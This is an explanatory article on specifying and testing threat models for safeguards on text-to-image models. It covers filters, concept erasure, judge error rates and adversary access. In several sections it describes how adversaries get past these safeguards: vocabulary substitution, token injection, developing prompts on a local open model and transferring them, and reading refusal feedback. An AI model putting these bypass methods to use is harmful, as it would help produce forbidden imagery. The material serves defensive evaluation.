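# Specifying and testing threat models for safeguards on text-to-image models

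## How text-to-image systems work and where their safeguards sit

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and the image generator inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with that company's products alone. Operators forbid some kinds of image, such as pornography, and add safeguards to stop the model from producing them. These safeguards do not always work. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that searches for child sexual abuse imagery online, found more of it made with AI than in any earlier year, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *What Concepts Lie Within?*.

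Some users write prompts to get past the safeguards. To judge how well a safeguard resists them, its developers need a threat model, a written statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and know, and what the defence must achieve. Without one, nobody can tell which attacks are covered by a claim that a filter "stops most attacks". *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang et al., 2025) proposed both a safeguard and a short threat model with two parties. The adversary submits prompts to get an image that the operator forbids. The model governor, which is the safeguard together with whoever runs it, must stop forbidden images while keeping the model useful. Each party's options depend on how the system turns words into a picture.

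### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open model, first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds a start token before them and an end-of-sequence token after them, then adds padding tokens until there are 77 positions. A neural network called the text encoder converts each position into an embedding, here a vector of 768 numbers, producing a matrix of 77 rows and 768 columns. For the eleven-word prompt "A man holding a red umbrella while walking in the rain", an example from Qi and colleagues, most of the rows hold padding.

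In each of the encoder's 12 layers, an operation called attention updates each token's vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens, so the row for "umbrella" can come to reflect the word "red". Qi and colleagues compared tokens by how strongly they draw on the rest of the prompt, and the end-of-sequence token ranked first for every prompt in two test sets, one harmless and one adversarial. Its row is therefore a rough summary of the whole prompt, and their safeguard uses it to decide whether a prompt is safe.

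Image generation starts from random noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, the latent, which is faster than working on pixels. A second network, the U-Net, estimates how much of the current latent is noise, and the system removes part of that estimate and repeats the process over many steps. One step has the form

$$z_{t-1} = a_t z_t - b_t\,\epsilon + \sigma_t n, \qquad a_t = \alpha_t^{-1/2}, \qquad b_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)}}$$

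where $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$ and $\epsilon$ is the noise estimate. The factor $a_t$ rescales the latent, and $b_t$ sets how much of the estimated noise to remove. The numbers $\alpha_t$ come from a fixed schedule, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$ values up to $t$, and $\sigma_t n$ is a controlled amount of fresh randomness. The steps count down, and $z_0$ is the finished latent.

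The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *SafeGen*. Each layer computes queries $Q$ from the latent, and keys $K$ and values $V$ from the prompt's embeddings. Its output is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{m})\,V$, where $m$ is a scaling constant. A region of the picture whose query matches the key for "umbrella" therefore receives more of the value for "umbrella". The U-Net repeats this at every denoising step.

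To keep the picture close to the prompt, the U-Net makes two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the system mixes them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c, t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \eta\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt's embedding matrix. The first term, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$, is the unconditional prediction, which leads towards a plausible picture with no particular subject. The difference in brackets is the change the prompt makes, in this case towards a picture of a man with a red umbrella. The guidance scale $\eta$ sets how far to go in that direction. At $\eta = 1$ the unconditional terms cancel, leaving the conditional prediction. The usual value is 7.5, which gives 7.5 times the conditional prediction minus 6.5 times the unconditional one, so by design the result goes past the conditional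 prediction. This matters for safety because guidance amplifies whatever meaning $c$ carries. If a string of odd tokens has an embedding close to that of a forbidden concept, guidance will strengthen that concept, even if a human reader would find nothing objectionable in the words.

After the last step a decoder converts the latent into pixels, and the image is ready.

### What changed with diffusion transformers

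Most research on safeguards has focused on models built around a U-Net, but newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image use a diffusion transformer instead. In a U-Net, cross-attention layers bring in the text, and separate self-attention layers relate parts of the image to one another. In most of the newer models, text and image tokens form a single sequence and pass through the same attention operation. For FLUX at 512 by 512 pixels, Zhang and colleagues report 512 text tokens and 1,024 image tokens, so each attention map is 1,536 by 1,536.

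Such an attention map has four blocks: text to text, image to image, and one for each direction between text and image. The block through which image tokens draw on text tokens serves the same function as cross-attention in a U-Net. The reverse block has no counterpart in a U-Net. It gives the text tokens information about the unfinished image, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out, so the representation of the prompt keeps changing while the image forms.

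Models vary in how much they mix text and image tokens. In a double-stream block, text and image tokens have separate weights and interact only in the joint attention, whereas a single-stream block applies the same weights to both. FLUX uses both types of block, according to *SHIFT* (2026), while the more recent Z-Image uses only single-stream blocks. These models are also trained to predict a velocity, which is the direction along a straight path between noise and image, whereas the U-Net was trained to predict noise.

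Text encoders have grown too. Stable Diffusion 3 uses three of them, according to *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026). NVIDIA lists a language model of about 4 billion parameters as the encoder for the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] model, as large as the image transformer it serves. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* gives 512 tokens as the default maximum prompt length for FLUX.2. The 77 by 768 matrix therefore belongs to an older generation of models. Some services depart further from the pipeline. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as part of the language model itself.

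These differences matter because many defences work by altering one component. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and Unified Concept Editing (UCE), two widely used methods for removing a concept from a model, change the weights of the cross-attention layers, which FLUX lacks. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that FLUX's T5 encoder adds another difficulty, because it produces sentence-level embeddings that make the usual similarity measures less effective for identifying the unrelated concepts the edit should leave alone. Single-stream models present a harder obstacle. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning Z-Image directly with earlier methods made it produce noise instead of pictures, because the weights that carried the concept also generated the image. The earlier methods ran on Z-Image only after the team froze the image pathway and confined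 the changes to text tokens.

Some defences can transfer to new models. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports strong results on FLUX after moving its edits from cross-attention to certain embedding layers. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes a method that alters only the CLIP text encoder. The altered encoder worked in FLUX without further training, but a second encoder-based method had only limited success in the same test. Transfer seems to depend on the method, so each defence has to be tested on each new model.

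The text encoder may also stop being a good place to look for unsafe meaning. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) reports that transformer-based models still followed prompts faithfully when the encoder's contextual embeddings were replaced with simpler ones that held only individual words and their positions. The image model therefore appears to do most of the language processing. If so, a meaning that arises only from a combination of innocent words might form after an encoder-level safeguard has made its decision. The experiment did not involve safeguards, so this is an inference, although Zhang and colleagues also argue that the encoder alone cannot reliably interpret such prompts.

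### Three places to intervene

A text filter examines the prompt, or the embeddings that the encoder makes from it, and can block the request before the system generates an image. Simple filters match keywords or classify the text. GuardT2I is more elaborate and uses a language model to turn the embeddings back into readable text, which it then checks.

Concept suppression acts during generation. ESD changes the model's weights. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a term to the guidance calculation that steers the latent away from unsafe regions without changing the weights. SafeGen, by Li and colleagues, alters the self-attention layers, which process only the image. This is meant to make suppression independent of how the adversary words the prompt.

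An image filter checks the finished picture and withholds it if it looks unsafe. Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker, for example, returns a black image instead.

Operators can combine these safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a service in which a language model checks the request before generation, a separate monitor then examines all text and image inputs, and the same monitor examines the output before the user sees it. A hosted service can enforce such checks because the adversary has no access to the machine that runs them. Li and colleagues observe that with open models, anyone running the code can delete an external filter. Developers can also filter the training data before there is a model to attack, as the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 did, but Qi and colleagues found that adversarial prompts still worked on the resulting model.

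Two kinds of adversarial prompt recur in this research. Vocabulary substitution replaces explicit words with indirect, natural-sounding ones that lead to the same image, which leaves a keyword filter little to catch. Symbol injection adds tokens that mean little to a reader but lie close to a forbidden concept in embedding space. It is easier to automate than substitution because a program can search for suitable tokens.

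### SafeGuider's two-party threat model

Qi and colleagues give each party a set of objectives and a set of capabilities, which the following table paraphrases in full.

| Party | Objectives | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | To generate unsafe content by getting past both internal defences (such as concept suppression) and external defences (such as text filters) | Can write adversarial prompts with vocabulary substitution and symbol injection; has white-box access to the parameters and architecture of the text-to-image model; has full knowledge of the deployed defences |
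| Model governor | Robustness: to prevent unsafe content across various out-of-distribution attacks. Practicality: to keep image quality high for harmless prompts, and to answer adversarial prompts with safe, meaningful images instead of blocking them completely | Works without direct access to the model's parameters, and so applies in white-box and black-box settings; integrates easily into various models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1 |

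An adversary with white-box access can read the model's weights and architecture, while one with black-box access can only submit prompts and look at the results. An out-of-distribution attack is unlike the examples the safeguard learned from. The second half of the practicality goal, answering an unsafe prompt with a harmless related image, is called safe completion. Qi and colleagues justify it on the grounds that some unsafe requests come from careless wording rather than malice, so a flat refusal penalises people who meant no harm.

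The statement describes a strong adversary but doesn't specify whether that adversary can also switch the governor off. A person who has the weights on a private computer can run the model without any safeguard, so the governor's robustness makes no difference. The statement makes sense only if the adversary can study the model but must still send prompts through a system that somebody else controls. Zhang and colleagues, whose threat model has the same two parties, make this restriction explicit. Their adversary can query the deployed model and observe its outputs, but cannot modify the parameters, tamper with the defence or compromise the software environment in which it runs.

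The governor's access is similarly ambiguous. SafeGuider doesn't need access to the image model's parameters, but it does need the embeddings that a text encoder produces. Qi and colleagues suggest that an operator can supply these by running a separate copy of the encoder, but this still gives the governor more than prompts and finished images.

Anyone using the threat model therefore needs to define "unsafe" and "access" before testing begins. The statement does not define "unsafe", but elsewhere in their paper Qi and colleagues name seven categories: pornography, violence, hate speech, harassment, self-harm, shocking content and illegal activities. Zhang and colleagues include imitation of protected artistic styles and leave the definition of risky content to the deployer's policy. Defining access means specifying whether it covers the image model, the text encoder or the safeguard's own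 weights, how many attempts the adversary has, and who controls the machine.

In their experiments, Qi and colleagues use different criteria for a successful attack on external filters and internal defences. An attack on an external filter succeeds when the prompt gets past it, but an attack on an internal defence succeeds only when the model produces an unsafe image. If a prompt gets past a text filter and the model then draws a harmless image, such as a man with an umbrella, the attack succeeds by the first criterion but fails by the second.

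## Defining the forbidden image and choosing the judge

To show that a model has drawn an unsafe image, a tester needs a written definition of unsafe images and a judge, either a classifier or a person, to apply it. Both choices can greatly change the results. When a judge labels 20% of the images unsafe, the true figure may be about 20% with one widely used judge and 39% with another.

### The content policy

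If risky content is whatever the governor's policy forbids, as Zhang and colleagues hold, the first step is to write that policy down. The seven categories that Qi and colleagues use, from pornography to illegal activities, are a reasonable start, but two people given only the category names could easily disagree about whether a surgical photograph is violent or a Renaissance nude is pornographic. A usable policy therefore also needs examples of what each category includes and excludes.

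The policy should describe images, not words. Among the harmless prompts in Qi and colleagues' data, one asks for bridesmaid dresses in nude tones and another for a medical training exercise on gunshot wounds. A keyword filter might block both, although the first would produce a picture of clothed women at a wedding. The second is less clear, because the picture could include realistic fake blood, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the policy says about medical scenes. The data also includes prompts in ordinary words that lead to pornographic images.

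Whoever sets the policy must also decide whether it covers what people can do with an image. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 669 requests for pictures that need not look shocking but would help someone cause harm, such as false records or diagrams that make a dangerous procedure easier to follow. Eleven recent image generators refused 2.45% of these requests on average, and GPT Image 2 had the highest refusal rate, at 5.38%. A forged identity card might come under "illegal activities" in the SafeGuider list, but a cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medicines, also in the benchmark, has no obvious place there.

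### The legal minimum and the limits on testing

The law sets some of the policy. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI-generated non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers purpose-built "nudifier" apps and any other system that could foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images because it lacks reasonable safeguards, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). ComplexDiscovery gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies.

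Any operator in the EU must forbid at least these two categories, and the usual research categories do not match them well. The ban on intimate images covers realistic pictures of identifiable people who did not consent. "Pornography" in the SafeGuider list is broader because it includes invented adults. Qi and colleagues judge sexual content with NudeNet, a nudity detector that cannot identify people or determine whether they consented. A low NudeNet score is therefore weak evidence of compliance. An operator could make the judge's task easier by forbidding every realistic sexual image of an identifiable person, with or without consent.

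Child sexual abuse material needs separate treatment because a tester who generates it may be committing a crime. According to a memorandum on the UK Parliament website, developers therefore cannot find out when their safeguards fail or check that a fix has worked. In November 2025 the British government proposed a defence for authorised testers that would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The defence depends on regulations made by ministers and protects only the people they authorise, so a university group cannot assume that it applies. Orrick notes that the EU's child abuse prohibition is subject to a "without right" defence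 under national law, and the position may differ between countries.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a further risk. Section 72 makes it an offence, with a maximum of five years in prison, to make or possess a program adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. It includes defences for crime prevention and for work on behalf of the regulator Ofcom. The section was not in force when the Act received Royal Assent in April 2026, and the official text lists it as prospective. A team would need legal advice even if it switched off the image model and tested only whether the text filter blocks such requests, because section 75 extends an existing offence to possessing advice or guidance on creating these images.

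For most developers, the honest course is to list the category as forbidden, leave any testing to an authorised body, and state in the threat model that they have not measured an attack success rate for it themselves. Results for adult pornography are not a substitute for that measurement.

### When the prompt labels are wrong

Many studies borrow a set of prompts that someone else has labelled unsafe instead of defining a policy. One of the most widely used sets is I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts from online communities. In 2025 Jin, Weng and colleagues had people relabel it for *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark of attacks and safeguards. The annotators found 1,708 of the prompts (36.3%) harmless or irrelevant and assigned another 1,651 to copyright infringement, a category missing from the original labels. The share labelled sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6%.

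Only 862 prompts, 18% of the set, fell into categories that roughly match SafeGuider's seven. Of the supposedly harmful prompts that Jin and colleagues collected from all sources, 36.8% were harmless or irrelevant, including 371 of the 500 from the message board 4chan.

A study that counts every I2P prompt as an attack will misjudge text filters. Let $h$ be the harmless share of the prompts, $f$ the share of harmless prompts that the filter blocks, and $m$ the share of real attacks that it misses. The study then reports a bypass rate of

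$$h(1-f) + (1-h)\,m$$

With $h = 0.363$, a filter that blocks no harmless prompts and misses only 5% of attacks would get a bypass rate of 39%, while one that blocks every prompt would get 0%. The measure therefore rewards overblocking. Qi and colleagues count this way because, they say, their adversarial sets contain only unsafe content. SafeGuider's recogniser passes just 1.4% of the non-sexual I2P prompts. If the relabelled proportions hold for that subset, it blocks nearly all the harmless ones.

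For concept suppression, the error runs in the opposite direction. Harmless prompts mostly produce harmless images, and each one counts as an attack the defence stopped. If half of the real attacks still work and harmless prompts never produce an unsafe image, the measured attack success rate is $0.637 \times 0.5$, or 32%. Tables that compare text filters with concept suppression on I2P therefore make the filters look worse than they are and the suppression methods look better.

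The relabelling also has a weakness, because the annotators classified prompts rather than images. Vocabulary substitution works by using prompts that read as harmless to produce unsafe images, so some of the 1,708 prompts may be working attacks. To check, a tester can run each prompt several times on the undefended model and keep those that yield an image people judge unsafe under the policy.

### How judges compare

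Checking every image by hand is slow, so most studies use a classifier. Two numbers describe how well it does. The true positive rate is the share of unsafe images it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe images it flags.

Jin and colleagues tested automated judges on 5,439 unsafe and 6,000 harmless images from ten models, all labelled by people. Q16, the classifier Qi and colleagues use to judge non-sexual content, found 41% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model that can read images, found 86% and wrongly flagged 2.9%. Two commercial moderation services rarely flagged harmless images but missed most of the unsafe ones. This may be partly because the unsafe images came from a prompt set that includes disinformation and copyright infringement, which a moderation service may not be meant to detect.

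More recently, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) also found large differences between automatic judges. Two people labelled 400 generated images, and the paper compared three judges with the agreed labels. Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker matched the labels on 59.0% of the images, a detector called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a service listed as Moderation API on 89.2%. An agreement rate is less informative than the two error rates because it combines them and depends on the share of images that are unsafe.

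Zhu and colleagues tested judges on 500 images that could help someone cause harm and 200 harmless images of similar kinds. Five detectors built for safety work found between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful images. GPT-5.4, given a general safety policy, found 62.6%. The team then broke the policy into explicit conditions for each kind of harm: the relevant content is present, the harm is substantial, and the picture itself supports the harm. They also added an exception for context that makes the image innocent. With these instructions, the same model found 90.8%. It flagged none of the 200 harmless images under either policy, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. Zhu and colleagues tested their own method on their own benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere, but it is still a good reason to write the content policy as conditions that a judge can check one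 by one.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, a short calculation can recover an estimate of the true rate. Let $p$ be the true share of unsafe images. The judge flags some of them correctly and some safe images by mistake, so the measured rate is

$$\text{measured} = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for $p$ gives

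$$p = \frac{\text{measured} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For Q16 and a measured rate of 20%, this is $(0.200 - 0.0635)/(0.4095 - 0.0635)$, or about 39%. The table below applies the same calculation to other judges, using Jin and colleagues' error rates.

| Judge | Unsafe images found | Harmless images flagged | True rate implied by a measured 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 20% |
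| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Llava Guard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 39% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 39% |
| Azure Image Moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% | 94% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% | impossible (above 100%) |

The correction relies on the strong assumption that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the test images as on the images used to measure those rates. *SafeVision* (2025) reports that, on a different set of images, GPT-4o labelled 82.4% of the safe images and 7.4% of the unsafe ones as safe. These figures give a true positive rate of 92.6% and a false positive rate of 17.6%, six times the false positive rate that Jin and colleagues found. With the *SafeVision* rates, a measured 20% implies a true rate of 3%, less than a sixth of the result for the same judge and measured rate using Jin and colleagues' figures.

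The assumption also fails for Q16 in Qi and colleagues' results. In one symbol-injection test, the attack success rate against a version of Safe Latent Diffusion, as measured with Q16, was 66%. If Q16 detects only 41% of unsafe images, the measured rate should never be that high. In another test the rate was 3%, below the false positive rate that Jin and colleagues measured, so the formula returns a negative number. Part of the first discrepancy may arise because Qi and colleagues generated three images per prompt, while the formula applies to single images. Even so, Jin and colleagues' error rates are not a sound basis for correcting Qi and colleagues' figures.

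The judge's error rates can also differ between defences. Concept suppression may leave a blurred or partly altered body that a classifier misses more often than a clear one. The defence would then look stronger than it is, and a single correction for all defences would not fix the comparison. A policy with several categories also needs an error rate for each, since a judge may be weak on some of them. In the *SafeVision* test, GPT-4o correctly identified only 65% of the hateful images.

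A weak judge also magnifies chance variation. With 400 images, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Dividing by the small gap between Q16's two rates widens this to 11 points, compared with 5 for GPT-4o. These margins do not include uncertainty in the error rates themselves. It is safest to have people label a random sample of the test images, drawn separately for each defence and category, and to calculate the error rates from those labels.

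### Harms that depend on culture

Human labels don't fully solve the problem, because people may miss a meaning that is obvious in another region. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts, covering six regions, based on documented symbols, gestures and practices that are offensive in one region and unremarkable in most others. It also includes 2,648 control prompts whose harm can be recognised without local knowledge.

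A language model then rated the harm in each scene from 0 to 10, once with no cultural instructions and once with the role and background knowledge of an expert on the relevant region. The average for the culture-specific prompts was 6.92 without the instructions and 7.74 with them. On the control prompts the averages differed by only 0.02, so the role did not make the model harsher in general. In another test, on East Asian prompts, the model in the role of regional expert gave an average of 7.67 with East Asian background knowledge, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with European knowledge. This suggests that knowledge of the region accounts for much of the effect.

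The gap of 0.82 points is modest, and an average does not show how many verdicts would change from safe to unsafe. The gap also varies with the judge model. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the regional role raised scores by 0.58 on the East Asian prompts, but also by 0.25 on the controls. The judges read structured descriptions of the scenes, not finished pictures, and were told which type of harm to rate. A judge without that information would probably miss more. All the prompts are in English, and the regions do not include Africa, Central Asia or Oceania.

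Jang and colleagues also sent a subset of the prompts through five image-generation services with their normal filters, and 96.3% passed both the text and the image filter. Whether this bypass rate represents failure depends on the policy. If a governor never decided to forbid a regional insult, the filter did not fail by letting it through. A service available in many countries should therefore specify whose understanding of an image counts, and use judges who know the regions concerned. Native speakers checked every culture-specific prompt in *CuRSE-Bench*, which is a much better basis for a label than a single annotator pool.

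### Keeping the judge separate from the image filter

If an operator uses its existing image filter as the judge, with the same threshold, the measured attack success rate will always be zero, because every image that reaches the user has already passed that filter. For example, if Q16 performed both roles and the model generated 100 unsafe images, about 59 would reach users at the error rates reported by Jin and colleagues, but the test would count none of them.

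Jin and colleagues use different models to filter and judge images in their attack tests. Multihead Detector filters the images, GPT-4o judges those that get through, and people verify the results. Against Stable Diffusion 1.5, 51.75% of the prompts from one attack passed both the text and the image filter, but GPT-4o judged that only 5.75% had produced a harmful image, and people confirmed 5.5%. The human figure never exceeds GPT-4o's for any attack or model in their results, probably because the annotators checked only the images that GPT-4o had flagged. If so, they removed its false alarms but could not find the harmful images it missed.

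A judge and a filter can share weaknesses even when they are different products. Q16, Multihead Detector and Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker all use features computed by CLIP, an older model that relates images to text, and may share its blind spots. In Jin and colleagues' setup, the text filter is GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model related to the judge. The filter also removes the unsafe images that are easiest to recognise, so a judge with similar weaknesses will find a smaller share of the remaining unsafe images than it found in a general test. To measure that share, people need to label a random sample of the images that passed the filter, including those the judge classified as safe.

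## Setting the adversary's access, knowledge and budget

How strong a defence looks depends on what the adversary can see and do. RECE, for instance, is a defence that removes a concept by editing a model's weights. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, two attacks it calls black-box succeeded against RECE 10% and 14% of the time, and two it calls white-box succeeded 64% and 49% of the time. A tester can't apply a standard correction for this gap because it differs between defences. Against SAFREE, which moves the prompt's embedding away from unsafe directions, the same black-box attacks succeeded 46% and 41% of the time, and the white-box attacks 38%.

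A threat model has to specify the adversary's access, knowledge and budget before testing starts, and a label such as "white-box" is too vague. The developer must decide whether the adversary can read the weights, what the adversary knows about the defences, what feedback follows each attempt, how many attempts the adversary gets, and which kinds of input the system accepts. These can vary independently. For example, someone who has downloaded an open model can read all its weights but may know nothing about the filters a website has placed around it.

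### The matching terms in NIST's taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) publishes a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning that treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones. An image service with safeguards contains both. The adversary's overall aim is "misuse", a term from the generative side that Vassilev, in slides on the taxonomy, defines as deliberately getting round technical restrictions that the owner of a generative system has placed on its use. Text and image filters are classifiers, so the terms for attacks on predictive systems apply to them directly.

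NIST lists six capabilities for attackers of predictive systems. The first four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at test time. The fifth is query access, which means submitting inputs and receiving the model's outputs. The sixth concerns limits the attacker may face on changing the training labels. An adversary who only writes prompts has query access and controls the test inputs. The adversary's knowledge is a separate dimension, ranging from black-box through grey-box to white-box.

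| Choice | Weakest setting | Strongest setting | Nearest term in NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | None | Can read the image model, the text encoder and every filter | Black-box, grey-box or white-box knowledge |
| Knowledge of the defences | Unaware of any safeguard | Knows every safeguard and how it works | White-box knowledge, which includes adaptive attacks |
| Feedback | A bare refusal | The image and the filters' scores | Query access that returns labels or confidence scores |
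| Number of attempts | One | No limit | None among the six capabilities |
| Input channels | A single text prompt | Text, images, edits and several turns | Data modality |

The first two rows share a term because NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including any defences. That definition works for a single classifier, but an image service usually combines parts from several developers, some public and some secret. Nearly every realistic adversary is therefore somewhere in the grey-box range, so calling an adversary grey-box gives a reader very little information.

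### Access to the weights

Anyone can download an open model such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a threat model for it should assume that the adversary has the weights. The choice between white-box and black-box testing is harder for a closed model. The main argument for white-box testing, made by NIST, is that it shows how a system performs against the worst possible adversary. Stronger attacks have also repeatedly broken published defences that researchers had tested only against weak adversaries. However, NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

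An adversary's access may differ from one component to the next. SafeGuider's recogniser bases its decision on a vector from the text encoder, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a public CLIP encoder. An adversary could therefore compute the recogniser's exact input even if the operator kept the recogniser's weights secret. The same would be true of a closed image model that used a public encoder. A claim about white-box access should list the components it covers.

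Keeping the weights secret doesn't rule out attacks that need weights, because the adversary can use another model's. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes this in its threat model for a commercial service. The adversary has no access to the service's internals but runs an open model locally. The open model's images are not good enough for the adversary's purposes, but the adversary can use it to develop prompts and then submit them to the service. NIST calls this transferability.

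### How transfer confuses the labels

Papers can disagree about whether an attack is white-box or black-box. Jin and colleagues class two symbol-injection attacks, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, as white-box, while Zhou and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues class both as black-box. Each label is defensible because developing the prompts requires access to the internals of some model, but using them against a different model requires only the ability to submit text. Jin and colleagues seem to mean the first stage and the other two teams the second, although Jin and colleagues also describe Ring-A-Bell as "model-agnostic" in their review of earlier work.

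The labels can also mislead about strength. When Jin and colleagues tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two white-box attacks were the least successful. Ring-A-Bell succeeded with 0.5% of prompts and MMA-Diffusion with 4.75%, compared with 5.75% to 8.25% for the three black-box attacks. The text filter in this test was GPT-4o-mini, and Jin and colleagues suggest that Ring-A-Bell did badly because a language model can easily spot the random tokens in its prompts. GPT-4o-mini's weights are not public, so none of the attacks had white-box access to the filter. An operator who relied on the labels might wrongly conclude that the filter had withstood white-box attacks.

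The value of a transfer test also depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Qiu and colleagues are concerned with a closed commercial service, but their default target is Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ring-A-Bell uses a CLIP model to develop its prompts, and the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also a CLIP model. The same prompts may work less well on a commercial model with an unrelated encoder. On the other hand, testing a defence with prompts developed without reference to it gives little evidence of how it would perform against an adversary who designs prompts to defeat it.

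A tester can name the model used to develop the prompts, the components whose weights the attack needed, and the system that received the finished prompts, instead of choosing between "white-box" and "black-box". Readers can then work out whether the result applies to their own service.

### The case for assuming full knowledge

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key, which is easy to change, should have to stay secret. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers. A model governor who follows it assumes that the adversary knows which safeguards are in place and how they work.

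Much of this information is already public. Qi and colleagues released SafeGuider's code, and their paper gives the safety score above which the recogniser lets a prompt through (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). Qiu and colleagues also released their code. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes the order of the checks, but not their weights. If a defence works only while the adversary doesn't know about it, a leak or a published paper can end the protection, and the operator may not find out until forbidden images appear.

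The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a filter has no real equivalent of the key. Its trained weights come closest, but replacing them means retraining and retesting the filter. Filters also lack the mathematical guarantees available for some ciphers. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, so developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice. An adversary who knows everything about a filter will therefore probably find a prompt that passes. A useful test measures how often this happens and how much effort it takes.

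Assuming full knowledge can also overstate the threat to a hosted service. The operator can keep the filters' weights and thresholds secret, change them without notice, limit the number of requests and close accounts. An outsider cannot directly run an attack that needs the gradients of a secret filter, and relying on that attack's success rate may lead the operator to choose the wrong defence. A filter that resists carefully optimised strings of tokens could still miss an indirect description in ordinary English, which any user can write. In the test by Jin and colleagues, the three attacks that did best needed no access to the image model's weights.

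A reasonable compromise is to assume that the adversary knows the design of a defence, because designs leak and are hard to replace, but not its weights and thresholds, provided the operator keeps those secret. The tester then repeats the test with an adversary who also has the weights and thresholds. The difference between the two results shows how much protection the operator would lose if they leaked.

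### Feedback and the number of attempts

An adversary can learn from each response which safeguard blocked the attempt, and so which one to work on next. A text filter refuses the prompt before the system generates an image, while Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker returns a black image after generation. An operator can send the same message in both cases, but the response time may still reveal which filter acted.

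Automated attacks can use feedback systematically. Qiu and colleagues describe how SneakyPrompt searches for substitute words, using a reward for passing the safeguards and preserving the meaning of the original request. It does this on a local copy of Stable Diffusion, where feedback is free. A service that returned detailed refusals would provide similar information about its own filters. NIST notes that attacks on neural networks can succeed whether a system returns only a label or also a confidence score, so hiding the scores, though sensible, offers limited protection. If the operator uses a commercial moderation service, the adversary may be able to open an account there and read the scores directly.

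Under safe completion, the adversary receives a harmless picture instead of a refusal. They may not realise that a safeguard has acted, but they can see which parts of the request survived. Whether this reveals more than a refusal probably depends on the system. The simplest rule for a test is to give the attack exactly what the service would give a user, and to add a second run that includes scores if the adversary could plausibly obtain them.

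The number of attempts matters because even if each attempt has only a small chance of success, the chance of at least one success grows with every attempt. Many tests submit each prompt from a fixed list once, which takes few resources and makes defences easy to compare. A real user, however, can rephrase a refused request and resubmit it. Image generation is also partly random, so submitting the same prompt twice can produce one safe image and one unsafe one. The threat model should specify whether resubmitting the same prompt counts as a new attempt.

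The query budget should count only attempts on the deployed system. An adversary with a substitute model can test as many prompts as the available hardware allows, and the operator will never see them. A limit of 50 requests a day therefore restricts only the final stage, when the adversary finds out which prompts transfer to the deployed system.

Some defences change in response to earlier attempts. The method that Qiu and colleagues propose, Embedding Sanitizer, removes harmful meaning from the prompt's embedding before image generation begins:

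$$\text{Emb}_a = \text{Emb}_s - \alpha \cdot S \cdot \text{Emb}_t$$

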